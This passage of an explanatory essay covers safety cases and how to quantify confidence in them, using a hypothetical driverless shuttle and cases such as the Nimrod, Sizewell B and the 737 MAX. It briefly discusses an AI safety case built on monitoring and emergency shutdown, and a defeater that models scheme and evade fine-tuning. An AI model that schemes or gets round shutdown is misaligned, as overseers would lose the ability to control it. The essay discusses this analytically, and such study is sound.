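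The weak point is the side claim that the engineers have identified every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting it with evidence that the developers diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Such evidence cannot show that the list of hazards is complete. Waymo, for example, learned only from cars in service that its software would drive into closed freeway lanes.

A company can avoid relying on a complete list by testing the total miss rate. If it could observe 6,000 real encounters, conditions that nobody had named would appear among them about as often as they do on the road, and a test with no misses would put an upper limit on the combined risk from all of them. That limit would still depend on next year resembling this one, and something nobody had considered might change, such as electric scooters becoming popular.

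Parts of the argument can still meet the standard, since the engineers can settle whether the scoring program counts correctly and whether the shuttles use the detector they tested. For the top claim, the best they can do is treat the list of unknown conditions as a separate doubt and estimate its size. In the earlier example, the shuttles met a new type of condition about every five days. At that rate, the company can hardly be confident that no unseen condition would change its decision. If the shuttles had gone a year without meeting anything new, its case would be much stronger, but still not indefeasible in the 2020 sense.

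### The case against safety cases

Critics doubt whether people should write such arguments at all. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is safe. She would rather they try to show that it is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

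The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nrimod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and their work became a paperwork exercise. They left many hazards unresolved, and hardly anyone with the power to act seems to have noticed. This kind of failure is more likely when a safety case is long. The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so few people will read all of it.

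The search for defeaters is partly a reply to Leveson, because it makes looking for faults part of the job. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and suggest that a second team write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. One strong defeater would be enough to make that case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend having people from outside the developer look for flaws. These remedies are sensible if the challengers are independent and someone has to answer them. A team that already believes its aircraft is safe can fill in defeater cards mechanically.

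Defenders can also point out that Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong. A checklist filled in by the same people might not have done better. And a company with a new kind of product often has no checklist to follow, so it has to argue in some form that the product is safe.

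There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Britain began to require them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The same reforms created a new regulator, and the fire itself had given companies reason to be more careful, so nobody can tell how much the safety cases contributed to any later improvement. Bloomfield and Rushby write that assurance cases have worked well for traditional systems but, in their experience, poorly for autonomous ones. Their long experience gives this view some weight, but Bloomfield also co-founded a business to apply these ideas. The Nimrod shows that a bad safety case can give false comfort. A good one plausibly helps, since writing down an argument does expose gaps such as the unadjusted scoring program, but the evidence for this is mostly the judgement of people who write and review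 safety cases for a living.

### Arguments drafted by language models

Safety cases take months to write, so companies have a reason to hand the work to language models. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had a model search a small company's documents about a wildfire monitoring system and draft 70 assurance cases about the product's cybersecurity, covering seven requirements of an EU law. Of the 356 items of evidence in the drafts, 307 (86%) cited a source. The other 49 are also useful because they may show where the company has no documentation. But the researchers acknowledge that they measured traceability, not whether the evidence was correct, so an argument could count as fully traceable while citing inadequate evidence, such as the shuttle's old check of the scoring program.

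Models may be worse at connecting evidence to claims than at producing plausible text. Ikhwantri and Marijan compared assurance cases drafted by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with human-written ones for the same systems. They could pair 75% to 99% of the human elements with a generated one, but the links between elements matched much less well. On a scale where 1 means the links were identical, GPT-4o scored 0.18 on one set of cases and 0.50 on the other. The pairing was also lenient, since the average similarity of the texts was at most about 0.1 out of 1. Newer models probably do better, and a generated case can be structured differently from the human one without being wrong.

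Models can also look for defeaters, but it is hard to tell how well they do. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) examines expert ratings of 171 defeaters that a model generated for a car's cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. Two experts scored how well each defeater identified the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the reasons given in the cruise control case, they agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%, slightly below the 57% expected by chance. Most ratings were favourable, which makes high agreement scores harder to reach, but the experts clearly did not share a standard.

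Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to rate defeaters in place of the experts, using the defeaters on which the experts had agreed. This makes the ratings more consistent, but it can't show which experts were right about the defeaters they disagreed on, which are the ones a company would most want help with.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 earlier works for NASA and found none that had demonstrated that using LLMs this way works. Some researchers had tested models on notations whose rules are in online manuals. Others had asked models to reproduce small academic examples that may have been in their training data. Graydon and Lehman also ask what a search for defeaters adds to ordinary safety analysis, since some published defeaters are failures, such as a loss of power, that hazard analysis should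 find anyway. If models have learned common patterns of doubt, engineers might do as well with a printed checklist. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which classifies defeaters from public safety cases, could be a starting point for one.

Their deeper objection will still apply to newer models. They argue that the hard part of a safety case is the thinking, and that a tool that produces finished text may tempt people to skip it. In the talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) distinguished cases that are good because people struggled over them from cases that are good despite the struggle. If the shuttle's engineers would find the frame-rate problem only by explaining in their own words how the scoring works, they could miss it when a model writes the explanation for them.

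A false defeater wastes a few hours of an engineer's time, while a fluent but false supporting argument can lead a regulator to believe that a danger has gone. Until someone shows that reviewers reliably catch such errors, the company has more to gain from asking a model to attack its argument than from asking it to write one.

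## How confidence in the argument affects the risk

Suppose reviewers have spent months challenging the shuttle company's safety case, and the engineers have dealt with every defeater they could. The company is now 95% confident that its shuttles cause at most one serious injury per 10 million miles. The 95% is the company's degree of belief in this claim about the shuttles, not the confidence level of a statistical test. A town that looks only at the claimed rate ignores a 5% chance that the true rate is higher, which would put people on the route at greater risk than the company claims.

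### Adding the doubt to the risk

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how to include that chance. Let qL be the claimed rate and pL the confidence that it is true. If the claim is false, nobody knows how bad the real rate is, but an assessor may be sure that it is no worse than some higher rate qH. An accident can happen either with a true claim or with a false one, so the two possibilities add up:

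risk ≤ pL·qL + (1 − pL)·qH

In their example, a system supposedly fails at most once in a billion demands. The assessor is 99% confident of this and sure that the system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The bound is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or one failure in 100,000 demands, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

For the shuttle, suppose that even if the claim is false, there would be at most one serious injury per 100,000 miles, because a worse fleet would have given itself away in supervised tests. Then

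0.95 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/100,000 = 5.95/10,000,000

which is about six times the claimed rate, or one serious injury per 1.7 million miles.

The shuttles themselves are no more dangerous than before. Suppose 20 towns each accept such a claim, and 19 of the claims are true and one is as wrong as it can be. After 10 million miles in each town, 19 towns have had one serious injury each and the other has had 100. That makes 119 injuries in 200 million miles, or 5.95 per 10 million. This is a reasonable figure for a town that can't tell which of the 20 it is, although no single town has that rate.

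The difference can affect whether the town tolerates the risk. In the earlier comparison, local car drivers caused one serious injury per 4 million miles, so the shuttle's claimed rate gave a positive risk balance, but the bound of one per 1.7 million miles does not. Because the bound is a worst case, it doesn't prove that the shuttles are more dangerous than cars, but the company can no longer say it has ruled that out. The bound applies to the start of service and falls as injury-free miles accumulate.

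### Stricter claims and fallback claims

A company might respond by claiming a lower injury rate. This hardly helps, as changing one figure at a time shows.

| Change to the shuttle's case | Bound: one serious injury per |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 million miles |
| Claim of one per 100 million miles, still with 95% confidence | 2.0 million miles |
| 99% confidence in the original claim | 5.0 million miles |
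| Worst case of one per million miles | 6.9 million miles |

Even a claim that the shuttles never injure anyone would give a bound of only one injury per 2 million miles at 95% confidence, because the 5% doubt alone contributes that much. In practice, the company would also be less confident in a stricter claim. It would do better to check its existing argument, or to limit the damage if that argument is wrong, for instance by capping the shuttles' speed so that even a very poor detector would rarely lead to a serious injury.

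Engineers have also tried claiming less than they believe. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the computerised protection system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough to show this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because engineers could claim more for the separate hard-wired system, and the regulators accepted this. At one stage, some people seem to have reasoned that if they were fairly confident the system met the original requirement, they could be certain it met the weaker one.

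Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, tested this reasoning in 2011. Suppose an expert says only that the failure rate is at most y, with doubt x. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement puts all of the expert's confidence exactly at y and all of the doubt on a system that fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

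y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

which is the earlier bound with a worst case of 1. To bring it down to one in 1,000 when y is one in 10,000, the expert needs 99.91% confidence. The doubt always has to be smaller than the failure rate the expert wants to rely on, and few experts can honestly say that theirs is. Later tests of the Sizewell software did support the figure of one in 1,000 with high confidence.

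After Sizewell, members of a government study group suggested adding a duty to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" alongside the existing duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had taken up the idea by 2011.

A chain of fallback claims is a more practical remedy. The company adds a weaker claim that should still hold if the main one is false. Suppose that in that case it would be 90% confident of at most one serious injury per million miles, and would expect the old worst case only if this claim failed too. The bound becomes

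0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × (0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁵) = 1.9 × 10⁻⁷

or about twice the claimed rate instead of six times. The fallback needs support that survives the failure of the main argument. If the main argument fails because the staged encounters were unrealistic, a fallback based on the same encounters fails with it. A separate radar that brakes for any large object would be better support.

### A claim that was wrong

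Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suggest that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in the Java Sea in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when it should not have. Boeing's hazard assessments had relied on assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to such a malfunction. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the NTSB was concerned that the crews' responses did not match those assumptions. Official guidance had allowed such assumptions without clearly explaining how to make them.

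According to FlightGlobal, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated after the first crash that MCAS, left unchanged, could cause 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. That is about one every two or three years. The FAA issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying. The second crash came a little over four months after the first.

AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA had concluded that 99 in 100 crews could follow the instructions and react within 10 seconds. If only 90 in 100 could do so, ten times as many crews would fail, and if crashes rose in proportion, there would be one about every three months. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that an expert panel later recommended 13 changes to the FAA's process, but that the FAA declined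 to discuss the 2018 assessment with the panel.

When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, it had averaged roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights. The previous 737 model had one fatal crash per 10 million, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The MAX figure comes from unofficial data. Because it rests on only two accidents, the true rate could plausibly have been between one in 4 million flights and one in 140,000. Even the lower rate is more than twice the previous model's.

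The MAX's record was bad, but far better than the worst case of one in 1,000 in Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's example. With a worst case of two per million, their bound would be about 20 times the claimed rate instead of 10,000 times. They observe that carefully argued safety claims usually don't seem to be very dangerously wrong. That is some reason to assume a milder worst case in aviation, though one aircraft's record can't establish how bad a false claim can get. Driverless shuttles have hardly any comparable history to support such an assumption.

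When the 737 MAX was about to return to service in 2020, the head of the FAA was "100% confident" in its safety. Littlewood (2020), in *FAA chief '100% confident' of 737 MAX safety as flights to resume*, replied that to English ears this declares that there is no doubt and is not a measure of confidence. In the formula, 100% confidence makes the second term zero, so how unsafe the aircraft would be if the claim were false no longer affects the calculated risk.

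### Combining confidence over an argument

Engineers have to derive the 95% from their confidence in the separate parts of the assurance argument. Suppose that, in the earlier argument for the detector, they are 99% sure that the scoring program found no long miss in the staged encounters, 98% sure that the program works, 90% sure that the encounters resemble those on the route, and 99% sure that the shuttles use the detector they tested. Suppose they are also 95% sure that these points cover every way the test could mislead.

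If the five points are independent, the probability that all of them hold is the product of the five figures, about 82%. If they may be related, the engineers can add up the doubts instead. The chance that at least one point is false is at most 1% + 2% + 10% + 1% + 5% = 19%, so the probability that all five hold is at least 81%. Both rules may understate confidence in the top claim, because the detector might be good enough even if one of the points is false. But if the company could claim only 81% confidence in its injury rate, the risk bound would rise from six times the claimed rate to about 20 times.

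Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on part of a safety case for an AI model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline. This claim depended on monitoring, revising the safety case and an emergency shutdown, and seven components of the argument needed a confidence figure. With illustrative figures, the product rule gave about 20% confidence in the claim and the sum of doubts gave zero.

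They then asked how sure someone would have to be of each component to reach 95% overall. If the confidence p is the same for all seven,

p⁷ = 0.95, which gives p ≈ 99.3%

and the sum of doubts gives almost the same answer. For an argument with 100 components, the figure would be 99.95%. Barrett and colleagues consider even 99.3% extremely difficult to reach, since one component is a forecast of whether executives would really shut down their own product. The rules also penalise thoroughness, because every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, even if the engineers added it to make a hidden assumption visible.

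In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use, partly for this reason. They choose a rule based on how the subclaims support the claim above them. The table applies their rules to three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the subclaims support the claim | Rule | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
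| All are needed, and they may be related in any way | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the later two if the earlier ones hold | 76% |
| Each covers a different part of the problem, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Take the weighted average | 86.5% |
| One covers everything the others cover | Take the highest | 90% |
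| Each supports the whole claim on independent grounds | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of rule affects the result more than any plausible adjustment to the three figures, so a reviewer should first ask why the company chose its rule. The newer rules do not raise the confidence in Barrett and colleagues' example. Detection, revision and shutdown each depend on the step before, so multiplying is the right rule, and confidence stays at about 22% before accounting for any further doubt about delays between the steps.

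### Networks and belief functions

None of these rules can represent complicated links between subclaims, but a Bayesian network can. When new evidence comes in, software recalculates all the network's probabilities. Engineers also use Bayesian networks to model how road conditions occur together.

Suppose the same team wrote the detector's requirements and the scoring program, and there is a 5% chance that it misunderstood what counts as a long miss. If it did, the program passes every detector, and there is a 50% chance that the detector is too weak. Otherwise, the program works, and the chance of a weak detector is 10%. A working program passes a weak detector 5% of the time and a good one every time. If the detector passes the test, the probability that it is too weak is 3.3%. Treating weak detectors and faulty programs as independent, with the same overall probabilities, would give 1.3%.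 The network gives a higher figure because the same misunderstanding can lead to a weak detector and stop the test from exposing it.

An engineer has to think of that misunderstanding before the network can include it. Bloomfield and Rushby object to converting an argument diagram into a network automatically, because the diagram does not show such links. They recommend the simpler rules by default and networks where the dependencies are complex.

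A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence there is. An assessor might give a claim 50% because strong evidence points both ways or because there is no evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting her leave part of her belief uncommitted. She might assign 70% to the claim being true and 10% to its being false, and leave 20% uncommitted. Her belief in the claim is 70%, and its plausibility, the share not assigned to its being false, is 90%.

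Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying their shares of belief, discarding the combinations that contradict each other and scaling up the rest to total 100%. Suppose one assessor assigns 70% to true, 10% to false and 20% to neither, and a second assigns 60%, 20% and 20%. The contradictory combinations make up 20% of the total. After rescaling, 85% supports the claim, 10% opposes it and 5% remains uncommitted.

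The rule can give badly wrong results when sources disagree strongly. Suppose one investigator of a shuttle crash is 99% sure that the camera failed and gives 1% to the brakes, while another is 99% sure that the software failed and gives 1% to the brakes. The brakes are the only cause that both consider possible, so the rule assigns 100% to the brakes. Lotfi Zadeh made this objection with a medical example. Researchers have since proposed many alternative rules, which can give different answers to the same question.

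Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, also splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. It links each opinion to a probability distribution, so uncertainty falls as observations accumulate. In the usual version, eight successes without a failure give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2, and 98 successes give 0.98 and 0.02. These three numbers describe the evidence more clearly than one percentage, but the risk bound still requires a single figure for confidence. The cautious choice is to use belief as that figure and count both disbelief and uncertainty as doubt.

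### Language models as a panel of estimators

Every method needs starting figures, and experts often disagree about them. Barrett and colleagues tried to get more reproducible figures from a language model by adapting the Delphi method. In this method, experts estimate a probability, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. The panel in the study was 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if they largely agreed. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had varied least.

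On 100 yes-or-no questions about events after the model's training data ended, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, even though the human forecasters had more recent news. But the panel also gave fewer extreme probabilities, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without much insight. For example, someone who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated if 40% of the events happen.

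The researchers then asked the panel about eight possible defeaters in a template safety case. It rated seven of them 62% to 73% likely to hold, and the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, 19% likely. Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, so the estimates are reproducible, but 50 copies of one model have the same blind spots, whatever roles they play. Newer models probably forecast better, but forecasting questions have outcomes to check against, while nobody is likely to find out whether 66% was the right probability that evaluators would bias their tasks under pressure.

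### Do the numbers measure anything?

Graydon and Holloway's NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), examined 12 methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, and one used weighted averages. Most of the inventors had supported their method with a single example that gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, changed them slightly, and got implausible results from nine of the 12.

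Some methods of calculating confidence can give a high score even when some of the evidence is poor. In one argument about 21 hazards, the overall score for safety was 0.801 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway replaced the good evidence about one hazard with very poor evidence, and the score fell only to 0.765. They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.079. Another method gave 86% confidence that the system was safe even when the assessor had almost no confidence that the list of hazards was complete.

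Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument sound, so an argument with one very poorly supported subclaim would never reach that stage. They also multiply the result by confidence that the list of hazards is complete, so the final figure falls almost to zero if nobody trusts the list. They add that if engineers split one claim into ten, each part has less evidence behind it, so confidence in each should fall.

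Averaging confidence across subclaims is the wrong way to work out confidence that every hazard is under control. Suppose reviewers accept 20 subclaims, each that the engineers have dealt with one hazard, with 99% confidence in 19 of them and 60% in the other. With equal weights, the average is 97%, but the probability that the engineers have dealt with all 20 hazards is at most 60%. Averaging is right when exactly one of several cases will apply, such as the next trip taking place either by day or by night.

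The replies also do not address Graydon and Holloway's main objection, that hardly anyone has tested whether the figures are accurate. Only two of the 12 methods had empirical support, which consisted of an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway want researchers to check that different people get similar results from the same argument, that different sound arguments for one system get similar scores, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Agreement alone is not enough, because a method that rated every argument "medium" would also produce it. Many practitioners are sceptical too. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of the 19 interviewees had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

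Vague words can mislead decision-makers too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, people understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways. But they also recall that managers of the space shuttle Challenger relied on overly optimistic risk figures while engineers worried about seals in the cold. A confidence calculation is probably most useful for finding which doubt matters most. In the detector's argument, the largest doubt is the 10% about the staged encounters. The next largest is 5%, so the doubt about the staged encounters would still be the largest if every figure were somewhat wrong.

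### Independent lines of argument

A company can also support the same claim in two ways. Suppose the staged encounters give 95% confidence in the shuttle's injury claim, and a separate study that uses radar to find people the detector missed on the route gives 90%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the claim lacks support only if both fail, so the doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the combined 99.5% by the confidence that the lines are independent. If that is 90%, the result is just under 90%, which is less than the staged encounters give alone. This seems too harsh, since a second favourable study should not normally make anyone less confident. If the lines overlap completely, the company still has the 95% from the better one. Counting that possibility gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

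The two lines are unlikely to be completely independent, however, because both studies count only misses longer than a second. The engineers believe that the shuttle can still brake after a shorter miss. Suppose there is a 3% chance that this belief is false and that both lines fail as a result. If the remaining doubts about the two lines are independent, the combined doubt is 3.1%, about six times the figure obtained by simply multiplying the doubts about each line. A British defence standard recommended two-legged arguments in the 1990s, but as Bishop and colleagues pointed out in 2011, it gave no guidance on how much confidence they add.

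Reducing the doubt about the argument to 0.5% would lower the shuttle's risk bound from six times the claimed rate to one and a half times, but reducing it to 3.1% lowers the bound only to about four times. A third study that also ignored misses of less than a second would not lower the bound further, so the company should spend its money on brake tests instead.

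## Deciding to deploy, expand or withdraw

The brake tests will leave some doubt about the shuttle whatever their results, and the town has to decide anyway. It can accept the doubt and let the service start. It can restrict the service, for instance to daylight or three shuttles, so that a mistake does less harm. It can require the company to redesign something or collect more evidence, or it can refuse the service altogether.

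Refusing a shuttle service can lead to more injuries if people would drive instead. Over the 365,000 miles that ten shuttles cover in a year, the town's car drivers would cause about 0.09 serious injuries, and shuttles that meet the company's claim would cause about 0.04. Refusing a ten-shuttle pilot that meets the claim would therefore lead to about one extra serious injury every 18 years, and refusing 10,000 such shuttles would lead to about 55 a year. But in the company's worst case, the shuttles would cause one serious injury per 100,000 miles, so ten would cause three or four a year and 10,000 would cause 3,650.

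### Whether more evidence is worth its cost

More evidence is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision. Suppose the company could spend £50,000 on a study that uses radar to find people the detector has missed. There is a 5% chance that the company's claim is false. If it is, in the worst case someone would be seriously injured about every 100 days. Suppose also that the study has an 80% chance of identifying such a fleet.

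If a bad fleet would otherwise run for a year, the study prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × 3.65 ≈ 0.15 injuries on average, worth £73,000 at the earlier £500,000 each. If the company would suspend the service after the first serious injury anyway, the study prevents only 0.04 injuries, worth £20,000. A good rule for stopping makes advance evidence less valuable. (The duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable would probably still require the study, since £50,000 is hardly in gross disproportion to £20,000.)

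With 1,000 shuttles, a bad fleet would injure someone every day, and probably several people before anyone found the cause. The study would still cost £50,000, so evidence that is only roughly worth its price for a pilot can be clearly worth buying before an expansion.

### Which doubts to tackle first

A safety team with twenty open defeaters has to start somewhere. Barrett and colleagues would begin with those that attack a step of reasoning, then take those that would force wide changes to the system or the argument, because such changes can make other work useless. They rank the rest with a score:

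score = (probability that the defeater holds + impact) / effort

Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the engineers refuted the defeater. All three inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a team can give them different weights. In the cyberattack safety case discussed earlier, one defeater is that new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks. It has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, which gives a score of 1.38. Another is that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. Its probability is 0.65, its impact 0.03 and its effort 0.8, so it scores 0.85. The team should therefore investigate the unnoticed attacks first.

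The formula can rank a harmless defeater too high. A defeater with a probability of 0.9, an effort of 0.5 and no impact would score 1.8, more than either of the other two. Barrett and colleagues note that their impact figures are about a tenth the size of the probabilities, and advise teams to test how much the weights matter. Multiplying probability by impact would be simpler and would put the harmless defeater last.

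A low score only postpones a defeater, which the team must still refute or have someone accept as a residual doubt.

### Growing the fleet in stages

A company can also start with a small deployment and expand it if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how fast it may expand. They consider the probability that a fleet will complete a given amount of further driving without an accident. Their confidence horizon is the largest amount of driving for which that probability stays above a chosen level.

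In the simplest version, an assessor states how confident she is that the system has no dangerous faults. The method assigns the rest of her belief to whichever failure rate gives the worst prediction. This is a middling rate, because a very high one would already have caused an accident and a very low one would hardly matter in future. A longer clean record lowers this worst-case rate, so the horizon is always a fixed multiple, k, of the length of the record. The table gives k for a required confidence of 95%.

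| Prior confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Horizon as a multiple of past driving (k) | Horizon as a multiple of past time, for a steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 93% | 10 | 2.3 |

If engineers are 92% confident in a fleet's safety before it starts operating, one year without accidents can justify 95% confidence that it will go another five years without one, provided the fleet stays the same size. Most of that confidence comes from the evidence gathered before operation began.

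A growing fleet uses up the horizon faster. If a company adds vehicles at a constant rate, starting from none, the total distance driven grows with the square of the time. A clean record of length t therefore corresponds to a distance proportional to t², and the record plus its horizon to (k + 1)t². The fleet reaches that total at time √(k + 1) × t, so the horizon in calendar time is

(√(k + 1) − 1) × t

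For k = 5 this is 1.45t, or about a year and a half after one clean year.

A clean record supports a much shorter period of operation if the fleet expands suddenly. Bishop and colleagues imagine five vehicles that run for two years in a controlled setting such as a mine. With k = 5, their clean record supports another 600 vehicle-months, enough for those five vehicles to run for ten years. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last only ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year, they last 15 months. Further clean driving lengthens the supported period, but that period must always be long enough for the company to notice a problem and react.

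Nobody could honestly be 92% confident that a detector in town traffic has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues concede this and suggest substituting a very low failure rate for zero, which works only over distances short enough that accidents would be rare at that rate. For the shuttle, the low rate is the one the company claims. Suppose the shuttles have driven 100,000 miles without a serious injury. With 95% prior confidence in the claim, the chance of a serious injury in the next 200,000 miles is at most about 4%. Roughly half of that comes from doubt about the claim, and the other half from injuries that could happen even if the claim is true.

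Ten shuttles would take 200 days to drive those 200,000 miles, and forty would take 50 days. If the town wants at least three months to spot trouble, it should allow no more than 22 shuttles at this stage.

### What a clean record does to the risk bound

Before the service starts, doubt about the argument raises the bound on the shuttle's risk to about six times the claimed rate. Clean miles bring the bound down, because they make the worst case harder to believe. A shuttle with an injury rate of q has a probability of about e^(−nq) of driving n miles without a serious injury. Its contribution to the bound is therefore proportional to q × e^(−nq), which is largest when q = 1/n and then equals 1/(e × n), where e ≈ 2.718. With qL for the claimed rate and pL for the prior confidence in it, this gives roughly

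risk ≤ qL + ((1 − pL)/pL) × 1/(e × n)

| Miles without a serious injury | Time for ten shuttles | Bound: one serious injury per |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.7 million miles |
| 100,000 | 100 days | 3.4 million miles |
| 200,000 | 200 days | 5.1 million miles |
| 1 million | 2.7 years | 8.4 million miles |

After 200,000 clean miles, the bound is about twice the claimed rate and has dropped below the town's car drivers' rate of one per 4 million miles.

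The exact result is a theorem from 2011. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. She needs 1,000 demands without a failure before she can believe a bound of one in 10,000. The rough formula gives 1.02 in 10,000, which is close, but it becomes too pessimistic when the initial doubt is large.

This is much weaker than proving the claim. Without any prior belief, 200,000 clean miles support a rate of only one serious injury per 67,000 miles. A fleet that injured someone every million miles, ten times the claimed rate, would still have an 82% chance of producing the same clean record. Confidence in the claim may not have risen at all, because a fleet that just misses its limit is almost as likely to have a clean start as one that meets it. The clean miles rule out a fleet that is disastrously worse than claimed,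 and the possibility of such a fleet was the main reason the bound was so high.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. With 80% prior confidence instead of 95%, the bound after 200,000 clean miles would be about five times the claimed rate, and with 50% it would be about 15 times.

An early injury would undo this. Suppose the assessor had put 95% on exactly the claimed rate and 5% on one injury per 200,000 miles. A single serious injury in the first 200,000 miles would cut her confidence in the claim to about 50%. In the staged-deployment method, one accident removes all confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable in the early days of a system that is supposed to be extremely safe.

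### Confidence before the first mile

Philip Koopman, who made the heavy-tail argument, argued in his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that a company exposes the public to undue risk when it relies on its accident-free driving to justify more driving. He made the same objection to arguments that a system is "probably perfect" and to the phased release of updates. In the outline of his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he states that safety testing without a driver on board is unsafe, even when done in small steps.

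The shuttle's figures partly support his view. In the worst case, the service has a 6% chance of seriously injuring someone during its first 200,000 miles. The people on the route bear that risk, and the company learns something whether or not anyone is injured.

Koopman also thinks companies declare success too soon. In *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, Koopman (2023) told San Francisco's transport authority on 24 October that each company had driven about 5 million miles in the city, but that proving safety would take more than 100 million.

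Yet Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, do not demand proof before deployment, since they accept that only large-scale operation can resolve the uncertainty. They imagine a company that has simulated 10 billion miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. Its data would still miss many events that each happen once in 100 million miles, and together such events could be common. So the company must have good reason to expect acceptable safety before it starts even a pilot. That expectation has to rest on as much testing as is practicable, rigorous engineering, a commitment to act on data from the fleet, and a sound safety culture. Koopman and Wagner reject the excuse that a company can aim for less safety at first because later updates will fix the bugs.

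This is also the best reply to Koopman's objection. The confidence horizon and the risk bound both take prior confidence as an input, and neither can supply it. A company can justifiably rely on the formula if it reached 95% confidence after months of outside challenge, but not if it chose 95% because the formula requires it. The number is the same in both cases, so the town has to read the safety case to see how the company arrived at it.

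The company could reduce the early risk by keeping a supervisor on board for the first 100,000 miles, by which time the bound has halved. It would have to count every intervention that prevented an injury as an injury. It would also have to make sure the supervisor was watching the road, unlike the operator at Tempe.

Koopman also objects that these calculations assume nothing changes. In December 2025 a researcher who had worked on the same problem replied to him on a mailing list, in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The researcher agreed that the assumption is normally wrong but defended the calculation as a check, because a safety claim that lacks enough evidence even when every past mile counts in full is certainly too optimistic.

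### Indicators that can prove a claim wrong

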